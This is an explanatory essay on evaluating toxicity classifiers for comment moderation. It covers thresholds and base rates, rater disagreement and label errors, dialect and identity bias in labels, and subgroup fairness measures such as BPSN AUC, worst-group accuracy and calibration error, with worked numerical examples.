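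The threshold also has to suit the site's base rate. Perspective's scores are based on the assumption that half of comments are toxic, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of only about 17% on a site where 8% are toxic. Adjusting for the base rate is not enough to set the threshold, because real scores are seldom accurate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that Perspective's F1 was highest with a threshold of 0.20 on Reddit and 0.28 on the Chinese platform Weibo, well below the 0.5 that *Optimus* uses.

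A simple way to compare two models whose scores have different scales is to make both flag the same number of comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) does this with Detoxify and several other classifiers, setting each threshold so that the share of comments flagged equals the share that is toxic. The numbers of false positives and false negatives are then equal, so precision, recall and F1 are too, and one figure is enough to compare a linear model with an encoder at that base rate.

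## How far do wrong and disputed labels limit the conclusions?

Raters make mistakes and disagree so often that an AUC difference of less than 0.01 can show which of two models better predicts one particular group of raters' answers, but not which is better at recognising toxic comments. Larger gaps, such as the 0.02 to 0.03 between TF-IDF models and encoders on Civil Comments, are harder to explain by faulty labels. Bias that many raters share is a more serious problem, because it affects the test labels as well as the training labels, so the measured error rates hide it.

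### How raters produce the labels

For their dataset of personal attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowd workers, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Raters could answer that there was no attack, or that the attack was aimed at the recipient, aimed at someone else, quoted or reported, or of another kind. They first had to score at least 70% on a ten-question test, which removed about the worst 2% of raters.

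According to Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a public copy of the Civil Comments data, ten raters judged each comment, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of them said it was. Even with ten raters, the label of a borderline comment depends heavily on who rated it. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. A random panel of ten would label it toxic 37% of the time. A panel of four would do so 52% of the time, because a two-two tie counts as toxic.

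Researchers usually report agreement as a coefficient that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues' raters reached 0.45 on one such coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha. To see roughly what that means, suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 comments, and five comments are flagged by both. They agree on 90 comments but would agree on 82 by chance, so the coefficient is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.44. Raters can therefore agree on 90% of comments and still disagree on two-thirds of those that at least one of them flags (10 of 15 here).

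Professional experience doesn't remove the disagreement. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found an agreement coefficient of 0.46 between pairs of moderators on a popular Reddit forum, and a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) found somewhat higher agreement, 0.63 among experts and 0.54 among crowd workers, when raters judged whether part of a discussion thread contained language that inappropriately targeted someone.

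Comparing two groups of people who labeled the same comments shows how reproducible the labels are. Wulczyn and colleagues had 20 people label each of 8,000 comments. They took the majority view of ten as the correct answer and used some of the other ten to predict it.

| Predictor of the first panel's majority label | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.885 |
| Three raters | 0.955 |
| Five raters | 0.971 |
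| Ten raters | 0.985 |
| Logistic regression on character n-grams | 0.972 |

The linear model predicted the panel's verdict about as well as five people did, and a second panel of ten scored 0.985, only 0.013 better. A model could exceed 0.985, since training on many thousands of labels could let it predict the average rater better than ten new raters would. But models on this kind of data are being compared over a range in which two careful panels already differ.

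### Slips, disagreement and shared bias

Labels can be faulty in three ways. A rater may make a mistake, such as misreading a comment, and would give a different answer on another day. Raters may hold stable but different views of what is rude. Many raters may also lean the same way because of something unrelated to toxicity, such as the writer's dialect. Adding raters averages out the mistakes and gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, but it does not remove a bias the raters share.

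Gordon and colleagues use comments that the same rater saw twice to separate slips from stable disagreement. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability $p$, the two answers will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so they can calculate $p$ from the share of contradictions. On Jigsaw's toxicity data they estimate an average $p$ of 0.12. If the rate were the same for every comment, raters would contradict themselves on about one in five repeated comments.

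They then remove the slips from each comment's votes. If a share $s$ of raters called the comment toxic, the share who would usually call it toxic is estimated as

$$s^* = \frac{s - p}{1 - 2p}$$

or zero if the result is negative. With $p = 0.12$, a comment that three of ten raters called toxic comes out at 24%, so most of that dissent is real. A comment with one such vote in ten comes out at zero, which treats the vote as a slip.

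Even a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would often contradict individual raters. Gordon and colleagues calculate that it would have an AUC of 0.73 against raters' usual answers, and contrast this with the 0.95 that models score against majority labels. This comparison exaggerates the drop because the classifier returns only yes or no, which lowers its AUC, as happened with the linear models that researchers scored on decisions instead of probabilities. If it returned the share of raters who object, it could rank comments better and score higher. The 0.73 reflects how often people would disagree with the classifier's decisions, so it is not comparable with the AUCs of TF-IDF models and encoders.

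Disagreement also varies between datasets. On the 0-to-1 disagreement scale used in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024), most comments in the paper's version of Civil Comments fall between 0.4 and 0.8, while most in a Wikipedia dataset are below 0.1. This may partly explain why the plain TF-IDF model's AUC on Civil Comments was well below the scores that linear models reached on Wikipedia comments.

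### A hand check of the models' errors

Van Aken and colleagues checked by hand how many of their combined model's apparent errors were errors in the labels. Of the Wikipedia comments, the model missed 1,794 labelled toxic and flagged 1,581 labelled non-toxic. They read a random 200 of each. On the smaller tweet dataset, they read all 55 misses and all 58 false alarms for the hate speech label.

| | Wikipedia comments | Davidson tweets |
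|---|---|---|
| Misses with a doubtful label | 23% | 9% |
| False alarms with a doubtful label | 53% | 10% |

Many of the doubtful misses quoted someone else's abuse or mentioned an insult to object to it, such as a comment telling editors never to call one another "an idiot". The doubtful false alarms included a comment calling the reader a "dumb Russian", which raters had labelled harmless. If the samples are representative, doubtful labels account for about 410 of the misses and 840 of the false alarms, which together make up 37% of the model's errors on this label.

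When van Aken and colleagues checked the labels, they already knew what the model had decided for each comment, and some of the false alarms they counted as toxic were spam, which Jigsaw's definition doesn't clearly cover. They checked only comments where the model and the label disagreed. Wrong labels are more common among those comments, so 53% is not the error rate of the whole dataset. If they used the challenge's full test set of 63,978 comments, the doubtful labels amount to about 7% of the toxic labels and 1.4% of the non-toxic ones, not counting any wrong labels that the model agreed with.

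### Judging a comment without the one before it

Some labels are doubtful because raters saw too little of the conversation. To measure this in *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. Three people in each group judged each comment.

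The majority label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%, when raters saw the context. Nine became toxic and four became harmless. One that became toxic, "Pigs Are People Too", answered a question about a user being a lesbian, but reads as an odd slogan on its own. "Burn a gay?" became harmless because the writer was asking how people might misread an emblem with a flame on it, although the comment alone looks like incitement.

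Because toxic comments are rare, changing 5% of the labels affects a large part of that class. Raters without context labelled 11 comments toxic and those with context labelled 16, but only seven comments were on both lists. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the 13 changes must come from ordinary variation between panels of three raters. The overall shift still seems real, because in a larger test with 10,000 comments in each condition, the toxic share rose from 0.6% without context to 1.5% with it.

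When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters more of the thread, the raters tended to ignore it, so the final version also asked whether the preceding comment was more or less toxic than the one being judged. That question may have made raters look harder for toxicity. Agreement was nearly the same within the group that saw no context (0.72) and the group that did (0.70), so raters can agree fairly well about a comment and still change their verdict once they see what it replied to.

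Giving classifiers the preceding comment did not measurably improve them, probably because few comments depend on it and only 151 of the 10,000 labelled in context were toxic. Civil Comments now includes a small set for further tests of this kind. TensorFlow lists 9,969 comments with both their original labels and new ones from raters who saw the preceding comment.

### Random mistakes in the test labels

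Suppose a share $a$ of the "toxic" labels in a test set and a share $b$ of the "non-toxic" labels are wrong, and that the errors are random within each true class. AUC compares a comment labelled toxic with one labelled non-toxic, and either label can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

| Labels in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the comment labelled toxic scores higher |
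|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | True AUC |
| Only the "toxic" label wrong | a(1 − b) | ½, as both comments are harmless |
| Only the "non-toxic" label wrong | (1 − a)b | ½, as both comments are toxic |
| Both wrong | ab | 1 − true AUC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{measured AUC} = (1-a-b)\times\text{true AUC} + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

With $a$ = 15% and $b$ = 1%, a model with a true AUC of 0.99 scores 0.912 and one with 0.97 scores 0.895. The gap between them shrinks from 0.020 to 0.017, but the better model stays ahead. Random labeling mistakes don't reverse the order of two models if the test set is large enough.

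The formula also limits how common random mistakes can be. A perfect model would score $1-(a+b)/2$, which is 0.92 in this example. Detoxify's BERT scored 0.9864 on the Wikipedia comments, so $a+b$ can't be more than about 2.7% there, averaged over the six labels. For the BERT that scored 0.970 on Civil Comments, the limit is 6%. The doubtful labels that van Aken and colleagues found add up to more than 8%. If those were spread at random, no model could have scored above 0.96 on the toxic label, yet their combined model averaged 0.983 over all six labels.

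The most likely explanation is that most of the wrong labels are on unusual comments. A quoted insult may score too low to be flagged, but it still scores higher than nearly every ordinary harmless comment, so wrongly labelling it toxic lowers the model's AUC very little. Such mistakes lower the scores less than the formula predicts, but they can favour one model over another.

Suppose 1% of the comments labelled toxic are really harmless quotations, about 214 of the 21,384 in the Wikipedia data. A model that wrongly scores them like real insults ranks them above nearly all the comments labelled non-toxic, while one that correctly scores them like other harmless comments ranks them above only half. The mistake raises the first model's AUC over the second's by about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is slightly more than BERT's whole lead over the tuned NB-SVM in the Kaggle challenge.

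That lead could therefore understate BERT's advantage in recognising toxicity, or it could come entirely from BERT reproducing the raters' habits. The scores alone don't show which is true. For the gap of 0.02 to 0.03 on Civil Comments to be false in the same way, 4 to 6% of the toxic labels would have to be wrong in a pattern that consistently favours the encoder. This is possible but much less likely.

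### Mistakes in the training labels

With enough data, random mistakes in the training labels should not change which model ranks comments better. If raters label a share $\alpha$ of toxic comments as harmless and a share $\beta$ of harmless ones as toxic, a comment with a true probability $p$ of being toxic gets a toxic label with probability $(1-\alpha-\beta)p+\beta$. This probability rises with $p$ as long as $\alpha+\beta<1$, so a model that learns it perfectly still ranks the comments correctly. The scores do shift, so the threshold has to be adjusted to match.

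Wrong labels can matter more when training data is limited. They may hurt encoders most, because a network that can fit nearly every training comment can also memorise the wrong labels, though the usual two to four passes over the data should limit this. But pretraining gives an encoder information about the language, so a few wrong labels on comments containing a rare insult may mislead it less than they mislead a linear model.

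The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with a small neural network instead of an encoder. Wulczyn and colleagues trained each of their models twice, once on majority labels and once on the share of raters who saw an attack. They scored every model by AUC against majority labels. Majority labels lose information because six votes in ten and ten in ten both become "yes".

| Model | Trained on majority labels | Trained on rater shares |
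|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| Neural network, words | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Neural network, characters | 0.959 | 0.966 |

On character n-grams, logistic regression beat the neural network by 0.003 with majority labels but trailed it by 0.004 with labels that recorded how the raters split. The network gained 0.007 from the more detailed labels and logistic regression almost nothing, which fits the idea that crude labels hurt flexible models more. On word n-grams, though, both gained about 0.009. Tuning tried only 15 random settings per model, so luck may explain part of these differences.

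The comparisons discussed so far can't show whether wrong labels harm TF-IDF models or encoders more, because none involved corrupting a known share of the training labels and then retraining both. The experiment does show that how a researcher turns votes into labels can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Dialect, identity and attitudes

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a bias that averaging the labels of more raters would not remove. They estimated how likely each tweet in two labelled datasets was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. For this they used an earlier model, trained on 60 million tweets and census data, that had learned which words are typical of different areas.

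In the Davidson tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet is in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label. In a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, its correlation with the "abusive" label was 0.35. It had almost no correlation with the hate speech label in the Davidson data (−0.06), so the association lies mainly in what raters considered offensive, and classifiers trained on these labels reproduce it.

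A correlation doesn't prove that the raters were wrong. The Davidson tweets all contain a term from a hate-speech lexicon, and some of those terms are slurs that Black speakers use as ordinary forms of address among themselves. Selecting tweets this way could produce part of the correlation. Sap and colleagues also state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

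Their experiment is stronger evidence. They had separate groups of crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five people per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat this as a hint about the writer's race. The third was asked to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

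| What raters were told | Offensive to you? | Offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet's dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Raters saw the same tweets in every condition, but giving them information about the writer cut "offensive to anyone" answers by about a quarter. The fall in "offensive to you" answers was statistically significant only for race. The experiment shows that labels made from the text alone depend on what raters assume about the writer. It doesn't establish the correct label for each tweet, because some raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and three-quarters of the raters were white.

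Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' attitudes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with raters' answers to questions about racist beliefs, free speech, politics and other topics. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black remarks and more in text written in African American English. A classifier trained on these raters' labels would miss attacks on Black people and flag Black people's harmless comments. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on this scale.

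In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether raters from the groups concerned would give different labels. They used 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a third chosen for mentioning African Americans and a third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five who were neither judged every comment.

The groups' ratings barely differed on average. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, and its difference from the African American group was not statistically significant. But for about 12% of individual comments, the African American or LGBTQ group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Two groups of five raters drawn from the same population would also sometimes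 differ by a point, so identity explains only part of that 12%.

About 71% of the contested comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups' averages matched exactly. A different set of raters would therefore change a model's overall score very little but could noticeably change its measured errors on identity subgroups, which researchers use to test for unfair treatment.

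Choosing raters by identity is an imprecise remedy because members of a group differ. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how a particular person would rate a comment. The person's earlier ratings, survey answers and demographic details all helped. But demographics guessed from the survey answers worked about as well as the true ones, which suggests that demographics add little once the survey answers are known. Using expert raters isn't a complete remedy either. Goyal and colleagues cite a classifier trained on experts' labels that flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in white-aligned language.

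### How biased labels hide false positives

When the test labels reflect the raters' bias, a false-positive rate can look acceptable even though the classifier wrongly flags many of a group's comments. In this invented example, two groups have each written 900 harmless comments. Raters label all of group A's correctly but wrongly label 180 of group B's as toxic because of the group's dialect. The classifier, trained on similar labels, flags 90% of those 180 and 5% of the comments that raters labelled harmless.

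| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 900 | 900 |
| Labelled toxic by mistake | 0 | 180 |
| Of these, flagged | 0 | 162 |
| Labelled harmless | 900 | 720 |
| Of these, flagged | 45 | 36 |
| Measured FPR | 5% | 5% |
| Actual FPR | 5% | 22% |

The measured FPR covers only the comments that raters labelled harmless. The other 162 wrong flags on group B count as correct detections and raise the classifier's measured recall. A stronger model can make the problem harder to see. If it flags all 180 mislabelled comments but only 2% of the comments labelled harmless, group B's measured FPR falls from 5% to 2%, while the actual FPR stays at about 22%.

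Borkan and colleagues warn that their subgroup measures depend on reliable labels, and that labels are not always reliable. They reduce the risk by also testing on artificial sentences that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and by using several raters for each real comment. Using several raters protects against individual mistakes, but not against a bias that most of them share. The artificial sentences avoid that bias but are much simpler than real comments.

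Labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Van Aken and colleagues checked apparent false alarms on Wikipedia by hand and considered more than half of them toxic, so the measured FPR there was too high. The direction of the error has to be checked for each dataset and group by having people who understand the comments relabel a sample. None of the comparisons described earlier between TF-IDF models and encoders did this for both models.

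### Predicting disagreement or settling it by vote

One response to disputed labels is to stop reducing them to a single answer. A majority vote treats a comment that 51% of people find toxic the same as one that everybody does, and it discards the views of outvoted groups. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that majority voting overrides minority groups' labels without anyone having decided that it should. Training on the share of raters who chose each label keeps more information, and in Wulczyn and colleagues' experiment it never lowered AUC, even though the test labels were majority votes.

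A site must still remove a disputed comment or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues make this point about models that predict the full spread of opinion. Even if such a model correctly predicts that 40% of people will find a comment toxic, 40% will object if the site leaves it up and 60% will object if the site removes it. The site's rule doesn't have to follow the majority, since a forum for abuse survivors may reasonably remove comments that most people would tolerate.

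A site has to make one decision about each comment, but it can keep the annotators' disagreement until then. If a model predicts the share of people who would object to a comment, the site can choose its own threshold, such as hiding comments that at least 30% would object to. It can also send contested comments to a moderator, which is the purpose of the system in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*.

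A predicted share still depends on whose opinions are in the training data. Jury learning deals with this by predicting how each rater would respond and letting the site choose the mix of people whose predicted votes count. A forum could give half the jury seats to women, or to people from the group that a comment discusses. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that moderators who tried the system chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of raters, which changed 14% of the toxicity decisions.

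## How can a classifier be accurate overall and still fail one group?

Overall accuracy counts every comment equally, so if few comments mention a group, errors on those comments have little effect on it. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 comments in a test set mention a particular group. Of those 2,000, 28% are toxic, compared with 8% of the other comments (the background). The classifier misses 30% of the toxic comments in both sets, but it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless comments that mention the group and only 2% of the harmless background comments.

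| | Background | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 7,840 | 560 |
| Of these, missed | 2,352 | 168 |
| Harmless comments | 90,160 | 1,440 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 1,803 | 288 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 77.2% |

The overall accuracy is 95.4%. If a developer cut the group's FPR from 20% to 2%, the wrong flags on its comments would fall from 288 to 29, but overall accuracy would rise only to about 95.6%. The base rates in this example are realistic. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, and Borkan and colleagues found that 28.4% of those that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic.

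In general, if the groups don't overlap, overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_g s_g A_g$$

where $s_g$ is a group's share of the test set and $A_g$ is the accuracy on its comments. Fixing the FPR raises the group's accuracy by 13 points, and 2% of 13 points is 0.26 points.

AUC hides the problem in much the same way. It measures how often the classifier scores a toxic comment above a harmless one, across all such pairs. Only 1.5% of the pairs here combine a toxic background comment with a harmless comment about the group. If the classifier ordered 75% of those pairs correctly instead of 95%, overall AUC would fall by only 0.003. That is less than BERT's lead over the tuned NB-SVM in the Kaggle challenge, so a model could have a higher AUC than another while treating one group much worse.

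### Comments about a group and comments by its members

An identity subgroup consists of the comments that mention a group, whoever wrote them, so the Muslim subgroup includes a non-Muslim's comment about a mosque and leaves out a Muslim's comment about football. The identity labels in Civil Comments cover only the groups mentioned. They can therefore be used to test whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims, but not whether it wrongly flags comments by Muslims more often than comments by other people. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data, makes the same distinction for its version of Civil Comments and notes that mentions are especially useful when commenters are anonymous.

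To measure how a classifier treats a group's members, researchers need to know who wrote each comment or use a stand-in, such as the dialect estimates that Sap and colleagues used, which are only a rough guide to race. Errors on comments that mention a group overlap with errors on comments by its members when people mention their own group, as in "as a gay man, I disagree". But a classifier could handle mentions well and still flag harmless comments because of their dialect.

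### Gaps in error rates

The simplest subgroup measures are the FPR gap and the FNR gap, each the group's rate minus the background's. In the opening example, the FPR gap is 18 percentage points and the FNR gap is zero. These gaps describe what commenters experience at one threshold and can be very different at another, so a gap measured at 0.5 is a poor guide for a site that hides only comments scoring above 0.9.

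Published versions of these measures also differ. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and wrote 22 measures in a common notation. One of them, the false-positive equality difference, adds up the absolute differences between each group's FPR and the FPR on the whole test set. The total grows with the number of groups, and it is the same whether the classifier flags a group too often or too rarely.

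Comparing a group with the whole test set also understates the gap between the group and the remaining comments, because the whole set includes the group. In the opening example, this only reduces the gap from 18 points to 17.7. But if the group appeared in half of all harmless comments, the same two FPRs would give a gap of only 9 points.

### Measures based on ranking

Borkan and colleagues compare the scores themselves to avoid relying on one threshold. Their measures include the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs that Khan reported.

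| Measure | Comments compared | Likely problem if the value is low |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments about the group | The model can't separate the two within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Toxic background comments and harmless comments about the group | False positives in the group |
| BNSP AUC | Harmless background comments and toxic comments about the group | Misses in the group |

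Their other measure, the average equality gap, compares comments with the same label, so there is one gap for toxic comments and another for harmless ones. Each gap is the probability that a random comment about the group scores higher than a random background comment, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither tends to score higher.

For example, suppose two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.8. The group's harmless comments score 0.5 and 0.7, and its toxic ones 0.9 and 0.95. Within the group, every toxic comment scores above every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the toxic background comment at 0.6 scores below the group's harmless comment at 0.7. Both equality gaps are 0.5, since the group's comments always score higher than background comments with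 the same label. No single threshold classifies all eight comments correctly. A threshold of 0.55 wrongly flags a harmless comment about the group, and one of 0.75 misses a toxic background comment.

Borkan and colleagues simulated several changes of this kind. In each one, the classifier separates toxic from harmless background comments well, and only the group's scores differ.

| Group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Equality gap, toxic | Equality gap, harmless |
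|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C. As B, with more toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D. Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| E. Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
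| G. More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

B and C have identical values, so the measures don't depend on the group's base rate. Subgroup AUC is perfect in B, although the classifier would wrongly flag many of the group's comments at a threshold that suits the background. *WILDS* likewise argues that subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes that a site can set a separate threshold for each group.

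The shift in A barely changes the three AUCs, because one well-chosen threshold would still separate all the toxic comments from the harmless ones. But if the site uses a lower threshold, it could wrongly flag many harmless comments about the group and few others. None of the measures detects F, yet a threshold just above the scores of harmless background comments would wrongly flag some harmless comments about the group. Ranking measures therefore can't replace error rates at the threshold a site uses.

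Pinned AUC is an older measure that Jigsaw researchers proposed in 2018. It is the AUC on a set that combines comments about the group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues advised against using it on real data. They tested an early version of Perspective on artificial sentences, half of them toxic, and found a pinned AUC of 0.87 for the word "gay". When they removed half of the harmless sentences containing that word, the value rose to 0.91, although the model hadn't changed.

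This happens because pinned AUC is an average of the three AUCs in the first table above and the AUC of the random sample, each weighted by its number of pairs. Removing harmless sentences about gay people reduced the weight of the BPSN comparison, where this model did worst, from about 25% to 17%. Real groups nearly always differ in base rate, so a difference in pinned AUC between two groups may have nothing to do with how the model treats them.

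### Worst-group accuracy

*WILDS* uses worst-group accuracy instead of AUC. It takes the comments that mention each of eight identities, divides them into toxic and harmless, and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 cells. Accuracy in a toxic cell is the recall, and accuracy in a harmless cell is one minus the false positive rate. This separation matters because a classifier could be equally accurate for two groups while wrongly flagging harmless comments that mention one and missing toxic comments that mention the other. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses these 16 cells. LaBonte and colleagues used four cells, so worst-group figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

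Worst-group accuracy counts a missed toxic comment and a wrongly flagged harmless one as equally bad, which is a drawback for anyone worried about false positives. In the opening example, accuracy is 70% on the group's toxic comments and 80% on its harmless ones, so worst-group accuracy is 70%. It would still be 70% after the developer cut the group's FPR from 20% to 2%. The same can happen with real models, since the standard-trained DistilBERT in *WILDS* did very badly on some toxic cells. Papers that report worst-group accuracy should also give the accuracy of each cell.

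### Calibration error by group

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the comments scoring near 0.7 are toxic. If scores are too high for comments about one group but accurate for other comments, a single threshold flags that group's comments at a lower probability of toxicity. AUC may not reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts comments into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between each bin's mean score and its share of toxic comments, weighted by bin size.

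Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments with standard training. The model's calibration error was 0.013 over all test comments, but among the subgroups it ranged from 0.039 for comments mentioning women to 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people.

Part of that contrast comes from group sizes. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warn in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that sample size biases standard estimates of calibration error, which makes comparisons between large and small groups unreliable. If a bin contains five comments, each correctly scored as having a 50% chance of being toxic, the share that is toxic will still differ from one half by 0.19 on average. With 500 comments, the average difference is about 0.02.

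Surana had 18,217 background comments but only 83 that mention Jewish people, spread over 15 bins. The paper gives bootstrap confidence intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the test comments, but these don't remove the bias from small samples and even show signs of it. For comments about Black people, the estimated gap from the background is 0.085, close to the bottom of an interval from 0.077 to 0.180, so the resampling mostly produced larger gaps. The model may well be less calibrated on these subgroups, but the figures probably exaggerate how much. Petersen and colleagues propose a calibration measure with less of this bias.

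### Does a higher base rate excuse a higher false-positive rate?

Raters label comments about some groups toxic more often than other comments, and this difference in base rates might seem to fully explain a higher false positive rate for those groups. The same dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. The tool's makers replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

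Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how both statements can be true. If $p$ is a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula follows from counting. Among $N$ comments, the classifier correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ toxic ones. For every correct flag, it makes $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ harmless comments gives the FPR.

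Suppose precision is 75% and recall is 70% in both groups. The FPR must then be 2.0% where 8% of comments are toxic and 9.1% where 28% are. If the site wants equal precision and recall in both groups, a base rate of 28% can therefore account for an FPR of 9.1%, but not the 20% in the opening example. In that example, only 58% of the flags on the group's comments are correct, compared with 75% in the background, and the difference in base rates leaves more than half of the FPR gap unexplained.

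The base rate does not set a minimum false positive rate. At the same base rate, a better model with 90% precision and 70% recall on the group's comments would have a false positive rate of 3.0% there. The formula shows which error rates occur together, but it doesn't show whether a model has to make that many errors.

If the group and the background have different base rates, an imperfect classifier can't have the same precision, FPR and FNR for both. Any two of these can be equal in principle. The table shows the group's rates if the background has the values above and the site makes two of the three equal.

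| Rates kept equal | Group's precision | Group's recall | Group's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 75% | 70% | 9.1% |
| Recall and FPR | 93% | 70% | 2.0% |
| Precision and FPR | 75% | 16% | 2.0% |

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the point behind the top row, that groups can have equal recall and equal precision only if their FPRs differ. The bottom row would be a strange choice for a site, since 84% of the abuse that mentions the group would stay up.

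### How the base rate gets into the scores

Different base rates alone don't make a classifier's false positive rates unequal. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers groups that differ only in base rate, so harmless cases look alike in both groups, as do toxic ones. A model that isn't given the group as an input then has the same false positive rate and recall in both.

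A text classifier has information about the group when a comment contains a word such as "gay" or "Muslim". If that word is more common in toxic training comments than in non-toxic ones, a model can reduce its average error by raising the score of comments that contain it, including harmless ones. The rate of toxicity among training comments that mention the group then affects how the site treats a person who has written nothing abusive.

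Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates (FPRs) needn't be unfair. In one example, an organiser must exclude people over six feet tall from a caving trip and knows only the length of their stride. Stride predicts height equally well for men and women, but men are taller on average. The organiser wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough, and 40 of the 80 men who are. To equalise these rates, the organiser would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall. Long concludes that fairness requires calibrated predictions and a suitable threshold, and that equal FPRs are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

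The argument is somewhat persuasive for moderation. If two comments each have a 60% chance of being toxic, it is hard to justify hiding only the one that doesn't mention a group. But the argument depends on scores being calibrated within each group, and Surana's results, though uncertain, cast doubt on that. It also depends on labels that don't exaggerate how often comments about a group are toxic. If raters mistake harmless comments about a group for abuse, a classifier can be perfectly calibrated to their labels and still be unfair.

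A gap in false positive rates burdens one group more than another, whatever the justification for it. Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing compares people in two groups who don't reoffend. The difference in their average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty for a high-risk rating. Similarly, if a flag delays a comment by two hours, harmless comments about the group in the opening example wait 24 minutes on average, while other harmless comments wait 2.4 minutes.

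*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that if scores are calibrated within each group, two groups can't have the same average score on harmless comments and also the same average score on toxic ones, unless their base rates (the share of comments that are toxic) are equal or prediction is perfect. A calibrated classifier will usually give somewhat higher scores to comments about a group with a higher base rate, so small positive average equality gaps are not by themselves evidence of a badly trained model.

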